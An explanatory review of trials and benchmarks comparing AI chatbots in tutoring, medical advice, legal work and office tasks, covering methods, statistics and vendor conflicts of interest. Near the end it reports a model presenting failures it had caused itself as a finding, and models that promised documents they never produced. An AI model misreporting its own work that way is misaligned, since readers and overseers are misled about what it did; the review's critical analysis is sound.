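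Naming a version doesn't prove that it was running. Jiang and colleagues list the same DeepSeek version that another team had tested nine months earlier, in July 2025. DeepSeek had released newer models since, so its website may well have been using one of them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check, and that they hadn't kept a record of whether they used free or paid accounts. (They also get CHART's full name wrong.)

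Using an API helps researchers identify the model they tested, but it may not reveal the precise build. In *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how, on 15 August, they sent five models 30 questions in Chinese about sight loss from brain disease. They report the exact name that each company's API used, but had to mark the precise build of all five models as "not verified". Blinded raters saw the answers in random order. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol scored highest for accuracy and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for coherence. Li and colleagues say they did not aim to produce a general ranking.

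All three studies asked each question only once. CHART requires researchers to describe any repeat testing but doesn't require them to do it. It also has them explain how they chose the number of questions. Zhou and colleagues reported making no formal calculation; their 58 questions were those left after they screened 192 candidates.

Some researchers do repeat their questions. *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots*, a study of advice on root canal treatment, tested five chatbots on three dates a week apart in July 2025. By the time the paper appeared in September 2026, the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro it describes were out of date. A reporting checklist can't shorten that delay, and it can go out of date too. The CHART Collaborative plans to review its own by the end of 2026 because the technology changes so quickly.

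## Experiments with students and teachers

A student who pastes her homework into ChatGPT can hand in correct answers without learning anything. ChatGPT's answers scored 90% on homework in the Illinois engineering course when it was used in roughly this way. Researchers therefore have to test students afterwards, without the chatbot, to find out whether it helps them learn.

Studies also need a comparison group. Suppose students who used a chatbot all term average 75% in the final exam and the others average 70%. The chatbot may have helped, or keen students may have been more likely to use one. A randomised trial largely rules out the second explanation, because random assignment puts about the same share of keen students in both groups. What the comparison group does instead also matters, because students might learn more with a chatbot than with no help, but less than with a good textbook.

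### Plain GPT-4 and a version that gives hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In autumn 2023, about 50 classes had four 90-minute maths sessions each. In each session, the teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

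The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice:

- No chatbot: students had their notes and textbook.
- Plain GPT-4: students also had a chat page much like ChatGPT's, with a short prompt asking the model to help them solve the problem.
- GPT-4 with hints: the prompt also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told the model to give hints but never the full solution.

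An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, contains the detailed results. Each chatbot group's score below is the no-chatbot group's average plus the chatbot's effect, which the researchers estimated after adjusting for students' previous grades.

| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4 with hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

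Plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Scores were low because the exam was hard, so the 17% drop was 5.4 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10 points. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% but made no measurable difference to exam scores.

Students who used plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less than the others, and those given hints thought they had done better in the exam, although they hadn't.

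Plain GPT-4 may have done harm by teaching students wrong methods, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems. Students may also have copied answers instead of practising, which is the explanation Bastani and colleagues favour. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and GPT-4's faulty reasoning on a practice problem had no statistically significant effect on how students did on the matching exam problem. But that estimate has a wide margin of error, so wrong methods could still account for much of the loss.

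If copying was the main cause, a more accurate chatbot would not have prevented it. Today's models would presumably solve nearly all of these problems, which would raise practice scores but might leave students just as badly prepared for the exam.

Both chatbots ran on the same model, so an accuracy ranking of models could not have predicted the difference between them. The trial can't show which part of the longer prompt mattered, because the version with hints also had the correct solutions.

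### An AI tutor against a physics class

A trial at Harvard had a much more encouraging result. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) divided 194 physics students into two groups. In the first week, one group studied surface tension at home with a tutor built on GPT-4, while the other covered the same material in class. The groups swapped the following week, when the topic was fluid flow. Every student took a short test before and after each lesson.

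The classes used active learning, in which students work on problems together and the instructor gives feedback, so the experiment compared the tutor with stronger teaching than an ordinary lecture. In Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), Miller said the course was already "very, very well taught."

The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after a class and 4.5 after a session with the tutor. The gains were therefore 0.75 and 1.75 points, which is why the preprint reports that students learned "more than twice as much" with the tutor. This ratio is sensitive to small changes because the gain from the class was under one point. If that gain had been a quarter of a point larger, the ratio would have dropped from 2.3 to 1.75. The abstract of the version published in 2025, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, uses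 "significantly more" instead.

The students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about 60 minutes of learning in class. They felt more engaged with the tutor than in class but did not enjoy the lesson significantly more.

Some of the results are missing, and more of them from the tutor's side. If all 194 students had finished both lessons, there would be 194 test scores for each method. The preprint has 174 for the class and 142 for the tutor. If weaker students were more likely to skip the lesson at home, the tutor's average would look better than it should. Kestin and colleagues did allow for students' earlier physics scores, and the tutor's advantage remained large, at 0.63 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely students' scores are spread, and dividing by it makes different tests roughly comparable. On the same scale, plain GPT-4's harm in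 Turkey was about 0.19.)

### Why the two trials disagree

The Harvard tutor worked very differently from plain GPT-4. The researchers gave it step-by-step solutions, and it led students through each problem one part at a time. According to KQED, it was also instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

But the Turkish version with hints also had correct solutions and similar instructions, and its users did no better in the exam than students without a chatbot. So the design of Harvard's tutor can explain why it didn't harm students, but not why it helped them so much.

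The most likely reason for the rest is what each chatbot replaced. In Turkey, every student had the same lesson from a teacher and then worked on the same problems. The chatbot only changed how they practised, and practising with a textbook is already a decent way to learn. At Harvard, the tutor replaced the whole class, so students could go at their own speed and get an answer to every question, which an instructor can't offer a room full of students. Some of the benefit may have come from the self-paced lesson rather than the chatbot. A third group, working at home with the same material and printed solutions, would have shown how much.

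The students also differed, and Harvard undergraduates may be better at using a tutor than the average teenager. Neither trial measured what students remembered months later. The Turkish students took their exam in the same session as the practice.

### What the 52 strongest studies found

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published an update of their review of AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers in their collection, 52 met their standard for evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 reported a randomised trial or a similar design, but only 32 passed the screening. A language model did the first round of screening, so it may have rejected some good studies.

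Students used the AI tools in 42 of the 52 studies, and teachers or tutors used them in 12 (two studies count in both groups). The reviewers conclude that AI is more likely to help students when they use it to understand something than when they have it do the work, but that neither use has consistent effects.

In a Brazilian trial, 85 business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the others, and did worse in a surprise test 45 days later. The shorter study time could explain part of that. In an American trial, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical subject. Those who could use AI knew more about the subject, immediately and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who had asked AI for explanations than among those who had it draft their essays, but the students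 chose how to use it, so this comparison isn't randomised.

Two of the largest trials found little benefit. Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a maths program for 6,997 American pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. The pupils completed fewer questions and did no better overall in a later test. In Türkiye, 28,833 students on an online economics course received either personal messages from GPT-4o or the standard materials. The messages raised midterm scores slightly but had no significant effect on the final exam.

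A trial in Sierra Leone by Google and Fab AI had a better result. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half of their maths lessons. Among 1,423 pupils, this raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching, and stronger pupils gained more. The pupils also worked in pairs towards goals set by their teacher and then discussed the material as a class, so the gain can't be attributed to Gemini alone.

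Students sometimes learned more with older study methods than with a chatbot. In England, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two texts by taking notes, using a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, or doing both. Both groups that took notes understood and remembered more than the group that used only the chatbot, but the pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. In a trial with 124 biology students, those who used a text-only chatbot scored lowest, yet the students found the chatbot easier and more engaging than searching a textbook. High satisfaction scores are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot teaches well.

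The studies also disagree about whether a chatbot should hold back the answer. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. Students who got the answer and an explanation immediately did better in the test afterwards than those who got encouragement and hints first. In a German trial with 241 pupils, extra prompts about study strategies brought no improvement over a standard chatbot. Walker and colleagues point out that teachers had written the guidance behind the hints in Turkey, whereas in Cao's trial the AI wrote its own. That may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that Cao's students got an explanation with every answer, which someone copying from GPT-4 could easily ignore.

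### When the teacher uses the chatbot

In England, 259 science teachers prepared lessons with or without ChatGPT for ten weeks. Those who used it spent 25 fewer minutes a week on preparation, a reduction of 31%, and their lesson plans were no worse.

The effect on students is less certain. Sungu and colleagues gave teachers in Türkiye a GPT-4o chatbot for one semester, in a trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 students. The students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. Most teachers used the chatbot to produce teaching materials and accepted them with few changes.

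An American trial of a program called Tutor CoPilot had the opposite pattern. The program suggested replies to 900 human tutors while they taught maths to 1,800 pupils. The share of pupils who mastered a topic rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, and pupils of less experienced and lower-rated tutors gained most. One possible reason for the difference is that a tutor has to decide at once whether a suggestion fits the pupil, while a teacher can print a worksheet without checking it. But the two programs also differed in many other ways.

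In a university economics course, AI suggestions helped 11 teaching assistants write nearly twice as much feedback on essays without spending more time. The students' revised essays were better, but they did not score higher on a later test.

### No trial between rivals

These trials mostly compare a chatbot with no chatbot, or two versions of the same one. To help a student choose between ChatGPT and Gemini, a trial would need to assign some people to each and then test them all. According to the summaries in Walker and colleagues' tables, none of the 42 student studies did this. Such a trial may still exist, because the review stops at June 2026 and its tables leave out at least one trial, the one at Harvard.

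*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies at universities, provides some indirect evidence. It found no statistically significant difference in learning between chatbot products, or even between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and suggests that course tasks rarely required anything the older model couldn't do. But the studies it compares had different students, courses and tests, which could easily hide a real difference.

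Two tools may also differ even when a study finds no significant difference between them. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports a maths experiment in which people received hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's hints improved by 17% and those without help by about 2%. The title claims equivalence because the difference between ChatGPT's hints and the tutors' was not significant. But the 274 people were split across three groups and four maths topics, with only about 23 in each combination, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

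A reliable trial comparing two chatbots would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² students per chatbot. If one chatbot were better by 0.25 standard deviations, about what Gemini added to ordinary lessons in Sierra Leone, they would need about 250 students for each. Two good chatbots probably differ by less, and detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,600 students for each. A trial that assigned whole classes instead of individual students would need even more. Both companies would probably have replaced their models by the time the results came out.

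### Google's arena for learning

It is much quicker to ask teachers which chatbot tutors better. Google's LearnLM Team did this in May 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four rivals (*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, 2025). 189 educators played students in 49 scenarios, each with a subject, a learning goal and a student personality. They talked to two models in turn without knowing which they were. Another 206 educators then read the pairs of conversations, about three readers to a pair, and chose the better tutor.

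To turn such choices into a ranking, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every chatbot a strength. If chatbot A has strength *a* and chatbot B has strength *b*, the model assumes that

probability that A beats B = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Leaving out ties, readers preferred Gemini to ChatGPT-4o, the model then running in the ChatGPT app, 61.0% of the time. With ChatGPT-4o's strength set at 1, Gemini's has to be 0.610/0.390, or 1.56, because 1.56/2.56 is 61%. Rankings usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess, by multiplying the base-10 logarithm of the ratio by 400. Gemini's lead over ChatGPT-4o is then 400 × log₁₀(1.56), or about 78 points. The same calculation for each rival gives:

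| Rival | Gemini preferred | Ratio of strengths | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 61.0% | 1.56 | 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 2.48 | 158 |
| OpenAI o3 | 74.2% | 2.88 | 184 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 81.8% | 4.49 | 261 |

The model also predicts the results of contests that never took place. Gemini is 4.49 times as strong as the older GPT-4o and 1.56 times as strong as ChatGPT-4o, so ChatGPT-4o should be about 2.9 times as strong as GPT-4o (4.49/1.56) and beat it 74% of the time.

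The ranking seems to rely on such predictions for every pair without Gemini. The LearnLM Team reports 1,333 match-ups, with an average of 6.8 educators for each pairing in each scenario. That total fits four pairings in 49 scenarios (4 × 49 × 6.8), whereas all ten possible pairings would have required more than 3,300 match-ups. So Gemini evidently took part in every match-up. The arena is fine for comparing Gemini with each rival, but it is a poor source on whether Claude or ChatGPT is the better tutor. Readers may have preferred Gemini to Claude for one reason and to ChatGPT for another, and a single strength score for each chatbot can't represent that.

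Leaving out ties also makes the leads look bigger. If 20 of every 100 readers had called it a tie, a 61% share would mean 49 votes for Gemini and 31 for ChatGPT-4o.

### How far to trust a test run by a competitor

Google took some sensible precautions. The educators came from outside the company and didn't know which models they were judging, and all the models had the same page and instructions. The paper also reports a less favourable result for Gemini. It tied with ChatGPT-4o when the educators who had played the students said which conversation had helped them more towards their learning goal. Only the readers clearly preferred Gemini. One educator wrote that "as a lazy student" they would have loved ChatGPT-4o.

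Google designed the test, and blinding the judges doesn't remove any bias in the design. Google's Gemini product team supplied some of the scenarios. Google had also recently built the teaching skills of LearnLM, an experimental model, into Gemini, and the 25-point scoring scheme came from its earlier work on LearnLM. Gemini may therefore have been trained in exactly the skills the scheme rewards. None of this is improper, but a test designed by OpenAI might have had different scenarios and a different winner.

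The results also depend on which models Gemini was compared with. Its highest win rate, 82%, was against a nine-month-old version of GPT-4o. The abstract doesn't list ChatGPT-4o, the closest rival, as a separate model. Gemini's 61% win rate against ChatGPT-4o was the relevant figure for someone choosing between the two companies' apps that spring. But it didn't reflect the apps' own features, because the team tested the models through APIs.

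Gemini's lead was usually smaller on tasks with a right answer. When the models marked 2,000 answers by Ghanaian pupils, Gemini and ChatGPT-4o each agreed with the experts' marks 84.1% of the time, o3 83.3% and Claude 80.8%. Gemini scored 87.4% and Claude 85.8% at spotting mistakes in maths conversations, but Google had replaced the original benchmark's judge, an OpenAI model, with Gemini. Gemini did have a clear lead in rewriting texts for a given school grade, missing the target by one grade on average, compared with 1.7 for ChatGPT-4o, the next best.

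An independent team could repeat the arena with its own scenarios, newer models and every possible pairing. That would remove the conflict of interest, but the result would still depend on teachers' ideas of good tutoring. Google's scoring scheme credits a tutor that "does not give away answers too quickly". The educators often criticised Gemini's rivals for revealing answers too soon, but Cao's students learned more when they got the answer immediately.

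## Tests of professional work and of people seeking advice

People don't necessarily get better results from a chatbot that gives better answers. Researchers have tested this with members of the public who had a medical problem to solve and with law students doing junior lawyers' work.

### Members of the public and ten medical problems

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues report a large randomised trial of medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The possible causes include meningitis and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around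 the brain).

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK each worked through one or two scenarios. They chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searched the internet before answering) or no chatbot. People without a chatbot could use whatever they normally would at home, and most relied on a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers.

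The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly, with no person in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model named one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per user's answer (95% confidence interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
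| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

Alone, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average. People who used them did so in fewer than 34.5% of their answers, significantly less often than people without a chatbot. The paper gives the comparison as an odds ratio of 1.76, which implies that people without a chatbot named a relevant condition a little under half the time. (The abstract says only that chatbot users did "no better".)

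The chatbots made no measurable difference to the course of action people chose. About 43% of all answers matched the doctors' choice, and each chatbot group scored within about two points of the group without one. GPT-4o beat Llama 3 by 16 points when the models worked alone, but that lead largely disappeared when people used them.

The models' ranking also changed from stage to stage. Llama 3 was best at naming relevant conditions when tested alone, Command R+ named them most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users included the most in their answers. Chance could explain much of this change, but the models' scores when tested alone were a poor guide to which one would help people most.

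### Where the information went missing

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when the models had the full scenario. Users' answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 points.

Some of the first loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Several people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which did little to prompt other suggestions. One user held back a detail to check the chatbot's suggestions against it.

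The models also made mistakes. One reply focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the user's problem. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The second loss happened because people struggled to pick the right suggestion. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. People listed 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. Choosing at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given about 34%, so people's judgement added very little.

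Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real people did with the models. When the researchers gave the models exam questions about the same conditions, some models scored above 80% while people using them scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and how well they did on a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did on it. A company that tests its medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss how poorly real people do with it.

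The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone with a real headache might describe it in more detail, or might be too frightened to. All three models are now old. A newer one that asked better questions could recover some of the first loss, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models would help real users or only do even better when tested without them.

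### Law students with two different tools

Noy and Zhang found in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that professionals with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks in about 40% less time and wrote better texts. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) that consultants with GPT-4 did better work on most tasks but were more often wrong on a problem chosen to be too hard for the model.

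GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, but as with the medical scenarios, a good exam score did not lead to much better work by the people using the model. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had law students do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4 and graded the results blind. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

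Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, repeated the experiment with two newer tools. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early model with a thinking mode. Vincent AI, from the legal publisher vLex, first looks up legal sources and then has a language model answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This should reduce the number of invented court cases, because the model is given real ones to use.

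The 127 students came from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. According to Michigan Law (2025), they completed six tasks developed with practising lawyers, such as writing an email to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI, with the tools assigned to tasks at random. Because everyone worked under all three conditions, a few exceptionally good students could not skew the overall result in favour of one tool.

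LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reported that Vincent and o1-preview both substantially improved the quality of the work in four of the six tasks. In five of the six, productivity rose by 38% to 115% with Vincent and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. A 140% rise means a student got 2.4 times as much done per hour, so work of the same quality would take about 42% of the usual time.

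The two ranges overlap so much that they give little reason to prefer either tool. The trial was also too small to compare the tools reliably on each task. Each task had only about 42 students per condition, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, by the rule of thumb for learning trials. The gain from having either tool could be that large, but the difference between two good tools is probably smaller.

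The tools differed more clearly in hallucinations, or invented material. According to the abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, o1-preview deepened the students' analysis but introduced some hallucinations, while students using Vincent produced about as many as students without AI. *Ready for Primetime* (2025), by Vincent's maker vLex, claims that Vincent hallucinated less than the students. The researchers' account is safer to rely on. A lawyer choosing between o1-preview and Vincent would have to weigh deeper analysis against the time needed to check every citation.

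This study compares a general model with a finished legal product, so it can't show how much of the difference came from Vincent's legal sources and how much from its language model. It is also nearly two years old. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports a later trial with about 100 law students, in which AI improved overall performance by nearly 60% and newer tools produced better work than older ones. The students who had used AI in the early stages understood the legal principles no worse afterwards, unlike the Turkish pupils who practised maths with plain GPT-4.

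### Blind comparison with a professional's work

Trials with people take months to organise, and each covers a single profession. OpenAI took a quicker approach with *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The occupations come from the nine largest sectors of the American economy, and most of the work in each happens on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which would take a professional about seven hours each on average.

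Suppose an accountant contributes a task based on her own work. She writes a request to find the errors in a client's expense records and explain them in a short memo, and she attaches the spreadsheets. She also submits the corrected spreadsheet and memo she would have given the client. At least three reviewers check that the task is realistic and clear, and she revises it after each round. The model then gets the request and the original spreadsheets, and produces its own corrected spreadsheet and memo without being able to ask her questions.

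A second accountant receives the request, the files and both unlabeled sets of documents, and decides which set is better or whether they are equally good. This takes more than an hour on average. OpenAI ran every model three times on each task and had three professionals judge each attempt, for a total of nine verdicts per model on each task. Ties count as successes in the headline figure, so a model that won three times, tied once and lost five times would score 4/9, or 44%, on the task. Counting a tie as half a success would give 39%.

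Patwardhan and colleagues published results for 220 of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, ahead of OpenAI's own models, matching or beating the professional 47.6% of the time. GPT-5 did better than Claude on accuracy, including calculations and following instructions, but lost marks for formatting, and Claude did better on appearance, such as slide layout. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 often promised a document but didn't produce it, or didn't use the files they were given.

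The margin of error for Claude's score is between about 2 points (if all 1,980 verdicts are independent) and 7 points (if only the number of tasks counts). The verdicts were partly a matter of taste, since two professionals who judged the same work agreed only 71% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but did not change their style, and Grok occasionally gave its name in its answers.

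### OpenAI as judge of its rivals

OpenAI designed GDPval, chose the tasks and ran the models, much as Google did with its arena for tutoring. Google's own model won Google's test, but OpenAI published a result in which a competitor beat GPT-5. Its researchers also ran Claude through Anthropic's website so that it could use a new feature for creating files. These choices make it hard to argue that OpenAI rigged the comparison.

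A developer can still gain an advantage after the first results. Patwardhan and colleagues saw that GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, so they wrote a prompt that told it to check images of its documents. The prompt got rid of black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and helped raise its win rate by five points. They did not report doing the same for Claude or Gemini. OpenAI also published the requests and files for the 220 tasks, so later models could be trained on them and score higher as a result.

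GDPval also leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. The models get all the relevant information in a single message, whereas an accountant may have to find out what the client wants, chase missing receipts and talk to colleagues. The models did worse when the researchers gave them less context.

### When a draft saves time

A win rate of 48% sounds like a coin toss, but it could still save a professional a good deal of time. Patwardhan and colleagues considered several ways of working, including one in which the professional tries the model once and does the job herself if the result isn't good enough. If the job takes her *H* hours, checking the model's work takes *r* hours, and the chance that the work is good enough is *w*, she will need on average

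*r* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

The time the model takes is small enough to ignore. If a job takes seven hours without AI, checking takes one hour and the chance of success is Claude's 47.6%, the average time with the method is 4.7 hours, a third less than without AI. The method saves time whenever the chance of success (*w*) is greater than the checking time divided by the time the job takes without AI (*r*/*H*), which is 14% here. If checking takes three hours, the chance of success has to be at least 43%.

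The calculation assumes that she can tell good work from bad. An experienced accountant usually can, though even the professionals in OpenAI's test often disagreed. The people in the medical trial mostly couldn't, so they couldn't save time this way. An unnoticed error, such as an invented case in a lawyer's brief, may also do harm that far outweighs the hours saved.

### Newer tests that disagree

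By November 2026, the models in the original GDPval paper were long out of date. OpenAI was now advertising "a new standard for professional work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost.

One outside test supports OpenAI's ranking. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, launched a set of 206 work tasks early that month. The best model at the time scored just 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). After the new releases, GPT-6.2 Astra took first place but did badly at software engineering, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). The same paper describes Fable 5.2 as "smart but expensive".

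A score of 12% on this test and one of 48% on GDPval are hardly comparable, because GDPval's figure depends on how good the human's work was and the tasks are different. Kan and colleagues think OpenAI was wrong to select fields by their share of the economy, because they expect companies to pay for the best models only where the returns are high. They therefore left out government and real estate, and included chip design and securities trading. GDPval's selection would be more useful to an estate agent choosing a chatbot.

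Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reached the opposite ranking in the same month. It tested six models on its own staff's work, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Could a model work at Epoch?

Epoch had run a first round in October. Each model got 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the models received about as much information as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

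The graders scored each model by the share of requirements it met on a rubric, which listed what they would also require of an employee's work. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a task with a score of 65% is still a failure. Epoch would have rejected every one of those pieces of work or sent it back for revision.

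The missing third also tended to contain the harder requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other language models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures, which it had caused, as an important finding about the models. A reader who saw only the report might have believed it. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but produced an overcrowded chart, while one of Epoch's designers drew a clean, simple one.

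In November, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 reached 82%. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard benchmarks into one number. The index had also been a poor guide in October, when GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on the work tasks, although Mantell and Stewart put them at 169 and 166 on the index. This may be partly because a single number can't show that models are good at different things. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, while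 Fable 5.1 scored higher in software engineering.

Eleven tasks are too few to measure the gap precisely. If November's round also had eleven tasks, all weighted equally, failing one completely could lower a model's average by up to nine points. The tasks also come from a single organisation, with its own preferences for charts and research questions. Fable's lead is decent evidence that it was the better choice for Epoch that month, but a law firm or a hospital would need to test the models on its own tasks.

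Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who wants to save money by letting a model do the grading. GDPval's automatic grader, which OpenAI trained to imitate the professionals, agreed with them 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another. Despite that average, the grader could still favor work by similar models.

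Another reason no model met the standard on any task is that Epoch removed a task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably on the first try, which was making a basic chart. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.
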